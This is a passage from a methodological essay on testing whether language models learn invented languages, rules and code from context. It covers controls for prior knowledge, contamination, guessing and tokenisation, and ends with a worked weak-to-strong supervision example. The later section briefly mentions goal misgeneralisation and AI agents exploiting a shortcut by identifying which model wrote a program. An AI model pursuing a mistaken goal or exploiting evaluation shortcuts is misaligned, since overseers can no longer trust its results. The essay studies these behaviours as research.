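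The unrelated languages were absent from this training but may have appeared in pretraining. They include Guarani, which Aycock and colleagues count among the languages that models have already seen. The scores also don't show whether reinforcement learning improved the model's use of grammar, because the model may mostly have learned to use the dictionary and examples better.

Pei and colleagues tried both kinds of training with their step-by-step analyses, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than when they put the analyses in the prompt. The trained models learned the format of an analysis but often filled it in incorrectly.

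### Learning by trial

A model that learns by interaction has to choose its own experiments. *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an invented language called Tinkatongue, in which every sentence has three two-syllable words, such as *soro kina batu*. The model exchanges sentences with a program. If the model's sentence is valid, the program answers *koro* and continues the conversation. Otherwise it answers *moko lira bani* and the conversation starts again.

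The instructions explained these replies and the general form of the language. A full conversation has four sentences, two from each side, and neighbouring sentences share at least one word. The researchers ran ten sessions with each of three models. On average, 34% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's sentences were valid, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for GPT-4o-mini. None of the models completed a conversation within 100 responses.

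This is weak evidence that the models cannot learn a language by interaction, because Tinkatongue has almost no grammar to learn. A sentence is valid only if it is on a fixed list of 100, and no rule connects the sentences on the list, so finding one reveals little about the others. If the language had 40 words, they would form 64,000 possible three-word sentences, and a random guess would be valid about once in 640 attempts. A model can also produce a valid sentence by repeating one from the program, and Swain and colleagues observed imitation.

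They also report that all three models recovered perfectly from negative feedback. But the recovery score was perfect even in sessions where a model never produced a valid sentence, so it evidently does not measure learning.

The twelve-word language would make a better test. The program could accept any of its 6,912 grammatical sentences, so a model could try *temluk*, see it accepted, and guess that *vakpik* will work too. After a fixed number of attempts, the experimenter would ask the model for new sentences without giving feedback. As a control, other models could receive random acceptances and rejections, which would show how well a model can do from its expectations about languages alone.

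Programming languages suit this route better because a compiler applies real rules and gives informative error messages. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built Cangjie-bench around Cangjie, a programming language first released in June 2024. Their agent has up to 15 turns to search and browse the documentation, run code and submit solutions to public tests. Hidden tests determine whether the final program is correct. The table shows the percentage of the 155 programming problems that each model solved.

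| Model | No documentation | Searching the documentation | Agent with documentation and test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 47 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 53 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 66 | 82 |

The column without documentation is a no-context control. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max knew very little Cangjie, so most of their success must have come from the material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly half the problems without help, so Cangjie is a poor choice of unfamiliar language for that model. The part of the benchmark that asks models to repair faulty programs also has a problem. All three models fixed more than half of the programs without documentation, probably because each program was already almost complete and provided a sample of the language.

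Running code was especially useful. Without it, Qwen3-Max solved 54% of the problems instead of 74%, little better than when it only searched the documentation. The feedback from running code seems to have helped mainly with the rules of Cangjie, more than with ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Without that feedback, the share of programs that compiled fell by a similar amount, from 81% to 59%, while about 90% of the programs that compiled were correct in both conditions.

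Shen and colleagues conclude that learning while solving a problem works better than fine-tuning for such languages. Their agents beat two smaller models fine-tuned on Cangjie, one of which solved 35% of the programming problems and the other 61% of a set of translations from Java. But those models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method works better. A fair comparison would fine-tune the same model that runs the agents.

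### Storing a rule in the weights

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to calculate the price of a shopping basket using 30 invented discount rules, such as 10% off for students who spend at least $50. For fine-tuning, the researchers had the model generate thousands of baskets and price each one while seeing only the relevant rules. They then trained it to give the same answers without seeing any rules.

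The trained model priced 36% of new baskets correctly, more than the original model did with all 30 rules in its prompt. Accuracy was only 30% when the training answers came from a model that saw every rule, so picking out the relevant rules helped. Llama 3.1 8B priced less than 5% of baskets correctly with the rules in its prompt and did no better after training. With the Kalamang book, Qwen3-8B's chrF score rose from 15.9 to 24.5 after training, but was still lower than with the book in the prompt.

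The baskets were new and a program computed the prices, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising answers. Language data need more care, because a model can produce many correct sentences by repeating or joining pieces of its training text. An experimenter can deal with this by leaving certain items out of the training set. The table gives examples from the twelve-word language.

| Left out of training | Test item | What a correct answer shows |
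|---|---|---|
| A random set of sentences | Any of those sentences | Very little, because the model has seen every part of them |
| The plural of one word, *musvi* (horse) | *musvik* | The model can apply the ending to a noun that it has seen only in the singular |
| One combination, *vumsa* (old) with *vakpi* (dog) | *vakpi vumsa* | The model can combine words that it has seen only separately |
| One construction, adjectives with objects | *tanvu temlu vakpi vumsa* (the child follows the old dog) | The model can extend a pattern from subjects to objects |

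The program that generates the language can apply these exclusions automatically. It should apply them to translations in both directions, or the model may learn *musvik* from a sentence it translates into English. The experimenter should also measure progress at several points during training, since scores on ConlangBench's a priori languages barely changed at first and then rose steeply.

A held-out item is a fair test only if the training data determine its answer. The last row of the table may not meet this condition, because a language could place adjectives differently in objects than in subjects. A model that has seen adjectives only with subjects cannot rule that out.

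*Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages* (Tosolini and Blevins, 2025) reports the same difficulty with verbs. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on artificial languages with between 1 and 64 verb classes. Verbs in different classes take different endings, as in Spanish, where "he hears" is *escucha* but "he eats" is *come*. Some copies of GPT-2 started with random weights and others with the usual pretraining on English. The researchers then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one with a wrong verb ending.

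After a million training sentences, the models recognised the right person and number at least 97.5% of the time for verbs they had seen, even with 64 classes. They did worse on held-out verbs, and the gap grew with the number of classes. When the wrong ending came from another class, they scored 50% on held-out verbs, the same as guessing. No learner could have done better, because there is no way to tell a new verb's class.

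Tosolini and Blevins therefore also showed the models one correct form of each new verb. Someone who knows Spanish verbs and hears *escucha* can work out that "they hear" is *escuchan* and not *escuchen*. The models that had started with random weights still did no better than chance. The pretrained ones reached about 68% after training on small amounts of data. The paper attributes this to copying, because the form in the example was also the correct answer about one time in six. But a model that copied in those cases and guessed in the rest would score only about 58%:

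1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 ≈ 0.58

Copying may therefore not be the whole explanation. Still, the high scores on familiar verbs overstated how much the models had learned about verb classes. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, and larger models may generalise better.

Tests of factual learning also need held-out items. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, along with questions about them. They discarded questions GPT-4o could answer without the documents, then trained several models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text.

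Memorising a document did not ensure that a model knew its facts. Some models trained on short factual outlines of the events and quickly memorised the outlines, but they improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. Models that trained on more varied documents improved more.

In another version, the researchers left out all the documents about one third of the events. Accuracy on questions about those events still rose, by only slightly less than on questions about events in the training data. Since the facts about the omitted events were missing from training, the models must have learned something more general, perhaps the kinds of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that some of the events overlapped. Converting the questions to multiple choice may also have made them easier to guess, since the check for guessable questions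 offered no answer choices.

Comparing a model's scores before and after training would have missed all this and counted the whole improvement as knowledge of the events. A better estimate subtracts the improvement on events that the model never read about:

learning from the documents = gain on trained events − gain on held-out events

The same calculation works for an invented language or statute. The experimenter can make two systems of the same kind, fine-tune the model on one, and test it on both.

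### Models that start without a language

The strictest way to exclude natural-language priors is to train a model without any natural language. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did this in *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026) with a model of about 300 million parameters. They trained it on streams of symbols from randomly generated programs, each with its own rules. Every training sequence came from a new program, so the model could predict the next symbol only by inferring the pattern from the earlier ones.

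They then fixed the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages, including English, Chinese and Arabic. They measured its uncertainty in bits per byte, where 8 means the model is guessing at random and 0 means it is certain of the next byte. After a million bytes of context, or about 200,000 English words, the figure had fallen from 8 to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, so the model had learned a good deal about each language's patterns from the context alone.

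Training a network from random weights avoids the main problem with pretrained models, because the network cannot recognise French under a cipher or draw on prior knowledge of English plurals. Pretraining on English can also slow learning. In Tosolini and Blevins' experiment, the pretrained copies of GPT-2 learned the endings of familiar verbs more slowly than those that started with random weights.

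But a model like this cannot read a grammar book or follow an instruction, so an experimenter can teach it only by example. From enough text in the twelve-word language, it might learn that *-k* never appears on a verb, but it could not connect the ending with the idea of more than one. It also needs far more text than a pretrained model, which can read a one-line explanation, and it still predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models.

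It is not free of priors either. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed their programs to share some statistical properties with human language, such as having a few very common symbols and many rare ones. They also chose the training settings based on how well the resulting model predicted natural language. Real text therefore influenced what the model was trained on, although the training data contained none.

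## Checking what prior knowledge still gets through

A pretrained model brings far more prior knowledge to an invented language than a network trained on random programs does. The usual check is a no-context control, which tests the model without the teaching material. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of the tasks this way. Such a low score can look reassuring, but the control cannot detect prior knowledge that becomes useful only when the model has the material. It also cannot show whether a model failed because of awkward spelling or an unusually hard rule.

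### Guessing words from the grammar around them

Some tests of vocabulary learning replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives of an English text with invented words and supply a glossary. If the rest of the text stays in English, a model may work out what many of the invented words mean without the glossary, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it learned them from the glossary.

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) measured how much meaning such guessing can recover. They took 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction and replaced the content words with nonsense such as *grolk* and *scrill*. They kept small words such as "the" and "into", as well as word endings, punctuation, capital letters and numerals. They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate each passage into ordinary English without a glossary.

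In another passage, a man "sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp". The model translated this as him moving into an apartment building with his wife, while in the original he moves into an apartment downtown with his spouse. The passage came from an unpublished student essay, so the model cannot have memorised it. But the essay describes a film, and the model had probably recognised the story, because its translation also restored the main character's name, Chow, which does not appear in the nonsense text.

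Lupyan and Yang scored how similar each translation was in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Translations averaged 0.59 against their originals and 0.43 against random passages of the same genre. In the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details, so 0.59 does not mean that the model recovered 59% of the content.

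The best result, 0.99, was for *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in the model's training data. In a separate comparison of nine pairs of passages on matching topics, passages from the training data averaged 0.69 and unpublished passages averaged 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs could easily be too few to detect a real difference.

The researchers also disguised the 150 passages in other ways:

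| Version of the text | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Nonsense content words | 0.59 |
| The word "BLANK" for every content word | 0.59 |
| Nonsense, with only full stops as punctuation | 0.56 |
| Nonsense for auxiliary verbs too | 0.56 |
| Nonsense for auxiliary verbs and prepositions too | 0.50 |
| Nonsense, all in lower case and without numerals | 0.48 |

Removing capitals and numerals did the most damage. An example in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) suggests why. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a disguised sports report published the same day and turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards". The numbers fit American football, and the model translated the rest accordingly, although it named the wrong teams. In another example, o3 translated a disguised post about whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat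 raw. It got the general idea right but many details wrong. Restoring one word, "Netherlands", brought the translation close to the original, although it referred to beef instead of bacon.

Models can infer much less from invented words in isolation. *The Gostak* is a text-based computer game from 2001 that combines English grammar with invented vocabulary. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas found that models without web access could not define its words when asked directly, but began to find roughly correct meanings after playing for a while. The initial failure suggests that the models had not memorised the dictionaries players have published for the game.

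A control for this kind of guessing must therefore keep the invented text and remove only the glossary. The experimenter can also shuffle the words to find out how much the grammar contributes. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal states, but its materials are useful here too. They were made from 750 English sentences and include versions with invented content words, shuffled lists of those words without any small English words, and versions with just one invented noun, verb or adjective. If a model can translate the invented words in sentences but not in shuffled lists, it is using the grammar.

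Prior knowledge is less likely to help with the twelve-word language, because it contains no English words and puts the verb first. It is much more likely to help with a relexified language that keeps "the", "into" and "his", especially when the model is a current one. Lupyan and Yang found that only models that reason before answering did this task well, and that base models could not do it at all. An experimenter who ran the control on an older or smaller model should repeat it on the model being tested.

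### Words that sound like their meanings

Most people match the made-up word *kiki* to a spiky shape and *bouba* to a round one. If models have similar associations, they can guess the meanings of some invented words from their sound. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 2,930 two-syllable words and removed any that existed in English, French, Japanese or Korean. Four models that accept both text and audio had to choose between opposites such as sharp and round or fast and slow. The expected answers came from an earlier study in which people rated individual sounds.

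For invented words, the models' average scores across written and spoken versions were above the guessing baseline of 0.50 on 68% of the 19 pairs of opposites. The figure was 84% for real words that imitate sounds or sensations, such as "boom", but the models may have already known those words. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, internally linked *p* and *k* with sharp, *m* and *n* with round, *a* with big and *i* with small.

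These figures measure how often the models beat the baseline, not by how much. The researchers also left out word-meaning pairs for which the human ratings predicted only a weak association, so a typical invented word should reveal less about its meaning than theirs did. Even so, the twelve-word language's word for "small", *pelki*, ends in *i*, which is a possible clue. A model asked whether *pelki* or *vumsa* ("old") means "small" might choose correctly without any teaching.

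Even if the experimenter assigns meanings at random, an invented word may happen to sound like what it means. A second version of the language, with different meanings for the same words, can cancel out this effect. For example, if *pelki* sounds like a word for "small", the sound helps the model in a version where *pelki* means "small" and hinders it in one where *pelki* means "old". The experimenter can average the scores from the two versions to estimate learning, and compare them to see how much the sounds mattered.

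### Strings that are hard to read

Unfamiliar text can also make a model look worse at learning than it is. Rare strings split into more tokens than common words do, so the invented version of a question is usually longer. The model has more tokens to track, and may misread or miscopy them even if it has understood the rule.

PLSemanticsBench can show how large the problem is. It has a set of short programs, a set of mid-length programs that a model translated from C++, and a set of very long programs generated by a fuzzer. The table lists the median token counts, which Thimmaiah and colleagues measured with GPT-4o mini's tokeniser, beside GPT-5 mini's accuracy under K.

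| Programs | Tokens, ordinary or swapped symbols | Tokens, unfamiliar symbols | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, swapped | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 81 | 142 | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Translated by a model | 538 | 873 | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 9,183 | 19,016 | 51% | 14% | 23% |

Swapped symbols add no tokens, so tokenisation cannot explain the losses of 20 to 37 points in that column. It could explain some of the losses with unfamiliar symbols, which grow from 5 points to 10 and then 28 as programs get longer. But longer programs also require the model to look up more symbols and track more values, and these scores alone do not show how much each effect contributes.

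For a better comparison, the experimenter can run candidate words through the tokeniser and choose ones that split into as many tokens as the words they replace. Wuggy, the program that supplied the invented words for the 750 sentences above, matches a word's length and typical letter sequences, but two five-letter strings can still split into different numbers of tokens. Each family of models has its own tokeniser, so a list that works for one may not work for another.

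If no suitable words exist, the experimenter can lengthen the familiar version, for example by giving its variables names that split into more tokens. The experimenter can also give the model a copying test. A model that cannot repeat *kesni vakpik nulke* accurately, or count how often *vakpik* appears in a paragraph, has trouble reading the text, and its translation score will understate how much it has learned. A model that passes may still have subtler difficulties with longer passages.

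### Systems that are hard for any learner

A model that translates French well may do badly in an invented language, even with the same kind of dictionary and grammar book, because the invented language has more exceptions, longer words or a more confusing grammar. The difference in performance doesn't by itself show that the model relies on what it remembers of French.

It helps to compare the model with people, who also did somewhat worse on respelled puzzles in LINGOLY-TOO's trial. But the result depends on which people take the test. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) reports a human baseline of 0.484 on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom's linguistics olympiad. On the same puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.730, GPT-5.4 0.425 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.313. On one puzzle, about the ancient language Pali, entrants averaged 39% at the olympiad's Foundation level and 61% at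 Intermediate level, so a model that scored 50% would beat the Foundation average but not the Intermediate one.

People also bring prior knowledge. An English speaker who has studied Welsh will find a verb-first language easier than one who has not. The most useful human measure is therefore the difference in scores between the familiar and invented versions of the task for similar groups of people. If people lose 5 points on the invented version and a model loses 30, the larger drop suggests that the model depended more on familiarity, but does not prove it, because people and models may find different things difficult.

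When no human participants are available, the experimenter can match the two systems directly by giving them the same number of rules and exceptions, the same sentence lengths and the same number of steps between question and answer. PLSemanticsBench comes close to this. The experimenter can also train a small network from scratch on each system. If it needs about the same number of examples for both, neither is obviously harder for a learner with no experience of them. This is only a rough guide, because such a network may still do badly on rules that a pretrained model handles easily.

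### Tests that enter the training data

Once an invented language is published, it can end up in a model's training data. ConlangBench (Jeong et al.) found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could translate Klingon, for example. If a language's dictionary is in the training data, what looks like learning from the prompt may be task retrieval, meaning the model is recalling what it learned in pretraining.

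An exact-phrase search, like the one Zimmerman and colleagues ran on eight text collections, can find copies but not paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for paraphrases in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They used a numerical measure of similarity to find candidates, then had a language model judge whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test item.

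They found such duplicates for all the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those in a set from the contest site CodeForces. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a list containing other lists, and the training data includes a differently written function that does the same. Any large collection of code will contain many ways to do such basic tasks, which makes the 100% figure less alarming. But standard filters would have missed nearly all the duplicates. The most effective method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and no method removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs.

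Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much such duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were only similar to the puzzles barely changed it.

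The gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, so the researchers call the generalisation shallow. But their comparison tests were weak. For MuSR they used detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so a real but modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

An experimenter who suspects contamination can generate a fresh language and compare scores on the old and new versions. A higher score on the old version suggests that the model has seen it. But if the model has learned how this kind of test works from published examples, both scores will rise and the comparison won't reveal the problem. To detect this, the experimenter needs a test of the same ability from a different generator, with different sentence patterns and question types.

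Keeping a test private prevents copying but makes results harder for others to check. Replacing it regularly takes effort and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, discuss both options and propose a third. The publisher would keep the text of each question secret and release the internal states that a model computes while reading it. Other researchers could have a model continue from those states and answer, but could not easily train on the question. The proposal depends on translating one model's internal states into another's. It would also protect an invented language poorly, because the publisher would release the answers as ordinary text, and any translations into the language among them would reveal its vocabulary.

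For most experiments, the simplest precaution is to generate a new vocabulary and grammar for each study and keep them private until the study is finished. The experimenter should also repeat the no-context control on every new model, because a test that was absent from one model's training data may be in the next one's.

### Answers that a model can guess

Multiple-choice questions let a model score points without knowing anything. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and picks evenly among *n* options for the rest, its accuracy *p* will be:

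p = k + (1 − k)/n

so k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

GPT-5 chose the right one of six options for 47% of the Camlang questions. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 36% of the answers. But few test-takers guess evenly. Lupyan and a colleague had earlier asked people what *stronk* meant in a children's story full of nonsense words, where it replaced "cricket". After hearing or reading the 600-word story once, 38% chose "an insect" from the options. Nobody who answered without the story chose it, although guessing evenly would have produced some correct answers.

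The experimenter should measure the guessing rate by giving the model the options without the teaching material and, if possible, without the question. The model may pick an option because it is longer, more specific or more plausible than the others, regardless of the question.

Another weakness is wrong options that are too easy to eliminate. When Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether models could match formal rules to English descriptions, they took the wrong options from closely related rules where they could. For the rule that evaluates the left side of a "less than" comparison, a good wrong option is the rule that evaluates the right side, because a rule about loops would be easy to rule out. For one description, Qwen2.5 14B chose the same closely related wrong rule every time, a confusion that unrelated options could have hidden.

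Free-form answers reduce guessing but do not eliminate it. Without the example sentences, the three models in Majmudar and Filatova's study still answered 15% to 27% of the olympiad questions exactly right. Some of those answers probably came from knowledge of the languages, and others could have come from clues in the questions.

### Removing one example at a time

Taking away all the teaching material shows whether a model needs it, but not which parts it uses. In August 2026, Majmudar and Filatova introduced the Question Damage Score, which counts how many questions depend on each example. It is a property of the puzzle, and the experimenter can calculate it before testing any model. For example *j*:

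D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example *j* and in no other example

The calculation checks the words of both the question and its correct answer. Take three examples from the twelve-word language:

1. *tanvu temlu vakpi*, the child follows the dog
2. *lutpe temlu nulke*, the child sees the bird
3. *kesni vakpi nulke*, the dog carries the bird

Suppose the questions ask for translations of *tanvu vakpi nulke*, *tanvu nulke temlu* and *lutpe nulke vakpi*. Two questions need *tanvu*, which appears only in the first example, so D(1) = 2. One question needs *lutpe*, so D(2) = 1. No question needs *kesni*, so D(3) = 0. Removing the first example should make the first two questions unanswerable, so a model that still answers them correctly must have got the meaning of *tanvu* some other way.

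At least one example had a score above zero in 46 of the 53 olympiad puzzles. Majmudar and Filatova removed the highest-scoring example from each puzzle and told the models to write "N/A" if the remaining information was not enough.

| Model | All examples | Highest-scoring example removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 |

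Only Gemini's fall was statistically significant. Small falls are expected because the puzzles average 16 examples, and removing one leaves most questions unaffected. The models also rarely indicated that information was missing. GPT-5.4 wrote "N/A" or gave no answer for only one of the damaged puzzles, and it had done the same when that puzzle was complete.

The researchers highlight 21 puzzles that Gemini judged unsolvable after a deletion but on which it scored at least as well as before. It did better on seven of them, including a Cherokee puzzle on which its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have remembered the puzzles or known the languages, and its perfect scores on Welsh and Swedish are consistent with that. But the 21 also include a puzzle on the Taiwanese language Saisiyat, on which Gemini scored zero both times. And because each model attempted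 each version only once, some of the improvements may be ordinary variation between runs.

In the Pali puzzle, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word. A solver can work it out even after that example is deleted. One question asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the rest of the puzzle gives the words for king, village and god, so the solver can guess that *hoti* means "is". The other asks for the Pali for "The meaning of the world is god", and the solver can copy *hoti* from the first question. Gemini scored 0.88 with and without the example, but it could have done so with no knowledge of Pali.

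The score also treats each written word as a single unit. If *musvik* (horses) appears in only one example, every question containing it counts as damaged if that example is removed, even if other examples teach both *musvi* and the plural *-k*. But the score misses damage to questions that depend on the removed example for its word order.

An invented language avoids much of this. The experimenter can check that a missing word appears nowhere else in the prompt, and the generator knows which endings and rules each sentence teaches. It is also better to compare scores on the damaged questions alone:

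reliance on the example = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

If a model gets 80% of those questions right with the example and 15% without it, the example accounts for 65 percentage points. The 15% it gets right without the example is a reason to look for clues in the grammar, the sounds or the other questions.

### Comparing four conditions

A comparison of familiar and invented systems, each with and without teaching, puts many of these controls together. Suppose an experimenter writes 100 short programs in ordinary symbols and rewrites them in invented ones. A model has to predict the result of each program, sometimes with the rules of the language in the prompt and sometimes without. The accuracies below are made up for illustration:

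| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar symbols | 60% | 90% |
| Invented symbols | 10% | 70% |

Each difference between two cells estimates something different, and each estimate depends on an assumption:

| Difference | Points | What it estimates | What the experimenter must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar minus invented, without rules | 60 − 10 = 50 | Retrieval | Guessing is equally easy in both systems |
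| Invented, with rules minus without | 70 − 10 = 60 | Learning from the rules | The rules do not simply lead the model back to something it knows |
| Familiar, with rules minus without | 90 − 60 = 30 | What the rules add to prior knowledge | The rules supply information and are not just a reminder |
| Familiar minus invented, with rules | 90 − 70 = 20 | The remaining advantage of familiarity | Both versions are equally hard to read and to apply |

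As a share of the points left to gain, the rules helped slightly more with familiar symbols than with invented ones. With familiar symbols, the model already got 60% right, and it gained 30 of the remaining 40 points, or 75%. With invented symbols, it started at 10% and gained 60 of the remaining 90 points, or 67%. The raw gains of 60 and 30 points therefore don't show that teaching works twice as well with invented symbols.

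The experimenter also cannot explain a score by adding retrieval and learning. The 50 points of retrieval and 60 points of learning total more than 100 because the model could solve many of the programs either from memory or from the rules.

The assumption behind the 60 points is the hardest to defend, because a model that learns what ★ means can still rely on what it knows about C. A fifth condition, which matches the symbols to the wrong rules, can help separate the effect of using the rules from other effects of having them in the prompt. Like the irreversible cipher, it keeps the form of the material but breaks the pattern. If accuracy in this condition is 25%, about 15 of the 60 points come from things such as seeing the expected format, and the other 45 depend on correct rules. Wrong rules might also mislead the model, which would make the 45 too high.

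All the conditions need the same questions, answer format and tools, since a coding agent might do most of its work in Python. The number of questions matters too. If the answers in each condition were independent, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 70% on 100 questions would be:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.055

The true difference could then plausibly be between about 9 and 31 points. Using the same programs in every condition usually narrows this range, because differences in difficulty between programs affect both scores.

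PLSemanticsBench tests every combination except unfamiliar symbols without rules, so we can't tell how much of the 56% that Qwen2.5 32B scored on the short programs under K is due to the rules. Some of it may come from prior knowledge, because the programs keep the structure of C. Even without rules, a model could reasonably guess that `i ◆ (i ★ 1)` at the end of a loop adds 1 to *i*.

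## Running a test of whether a model follows intent beyond its supervisor

The controls so far assume that the teaching material is correct. In a weak-to-strong experiment, some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, and the experimenter wants to know whether the strong student learns the rule the supervisor was trying to apply or just copies the labels. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind in an invented language or fictional rule system. The lost property statute can show how one might work, using made-up results.

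### A worked experiment

Under the imaginary town's statute, finders keep lost objects, except that harbour finds go to the harbour master and night finds go to the nearest resident. If both exceptions apply, the night rule prevails. The weak supervisor has mastered everything except this last point, which it gets backwards:

```
def supervisor(case):
    if case.harbour:
        return "harbour master"
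    if case.night:
        return case.nearest_resident
    return case.finder
```

A small language model fine-tuned on a few correct rulings would be a more realistic supervisor, but its mistakes would be harder to describe exactly.

The supervisor labels several thousand random cases, and the experimenter fine-tunes the strong student on those labels. To find the ceiling on the student's performance, the experimenter fine-tunes a second copy of the model on correct rulings. Both copies then decide 1,000 new cases. In 700 of them, at most one exception applies. The other 300 are conflict cases, in which someone finds the object in the harbour at night.

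The person who lost the item, the finder, the nearest resident and the harbour master are always four different people, so each answer to a conflict case points to a different rule. The nearest resident is the correct answer under the intended rule, the harbour master is the supervisor's wrong answer, and the person who lost the item is the default answer in the real world.

The supervisor gets the 700 simpler cases right and all 300 conflict cases wrong, so its accuracy is 70%. Suppose the student scores 85% and the ceiling is 95%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then:

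PGR = (85 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.6

### Three students with the same score

A PGR of 0.6 sounds like a fairly good result, but very different students could achieve it. Each student in this table gets 850 cases right:

| | Simpler cases: intended rule | Simpler cases: ordinary law | Conflict cases: intended rule | Conflict cases: supervisor's error | Conflict cases: ordinary law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
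| Supervisor | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Student A | 700 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Student B | 550 | 150 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Student C | 700 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Ceiling | 700 | 0 | 250 | 50 | 0 |

Student A copies the supervisor's mistake in half the conflict cases. Student B never copies it, but sometimes returns objects to their original owners in easy cases that the supervisor gets right. Student C gets every easy case right, but falls back on ordinary law when the exceptions contradict each other. Only Student A has a problem with imitation, while the other two need help setting aside what they learned in pretraining.

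On the conflict cases alone, the PGR is 0.6 for Students A and C and 1.2 for Student B, which does better on these cases than the ceiling model. This separates Student B from the other two, but telling A from C requires looking at their wrong answers.

Researchers use a similar check to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the true goal and the mistaken one, in 256 test levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. An agent that does badly on the true goal but well on the mistaken one is capable enough but has the wrong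 goal, while one that does badly on both may lack the ability to pursue either.

The experimenter should also train a copy of the student on the same labels after shuffling them among the cases. If the copy still scores high, the student is not getting its answers from the supervision. This can happen even in a carefully built test. In the automated research project described earlier, Wen and colleagues had tried to remove exploitable patterns from their data, but their AI agents still judged computer programs by working out which language model had written them.

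### When the labels fit more than one rule

The supervisor names the harbour master in every conflict case, so none of the three students could have learned from the labels that the night rule prevails. A student with no other information about the town should learn that the harbour rule prevails.

To see that no training method can solve this, imagine a second town where the harbour rule really does prevail and the supervisor makes no mistakes. Its labels are identical to those in the first town. A student that has only the labels must therefore behave the same way in both towns:

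P(nearest resident | labels) + P(harbour master | labels) ≤ 1

The first probability is its accuracy on conflict cases in the first town, and the second is its accuracy on those in the second town. The average of the two cannot exceed one half.

Removing the conflict cases from training would stop the labels from contradicting the intended rule, but the remaining labels would fit both rules equally well. A preference for simpler rules wouldn't break the tie, because the two programs differ only in the order of two checks and are equally simple. Simplicity would help more if the supervisor made its mistakes at random, because most labels in conflict cases would then be right, and the statute would be a much simpler explanation of the data than a list of unrelated exceptions.

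Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, measured what a model does when two rules fit its training data equally well. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples that map two numbers to a third in the pattern (y − 2, y + 2) → y. The model can get every example right by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. For the test pair (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

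After ordinary fine-tuning, 65.3% of the model's answers followed the first rule and 34.7% followed the second. These add up to 100%, so the model had learned the arithmetic, and its answers varied only in which number they used. The first number was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the preference could be due to the numbers' positions or to how they were written.

The researchers then told the model during training which number mattered and removed this hint for the test. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the intended rule.

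| Training | First number intended | Second number intended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3 | 34.7 |
| Correct hint before each example | 54.2 | 51.6 |
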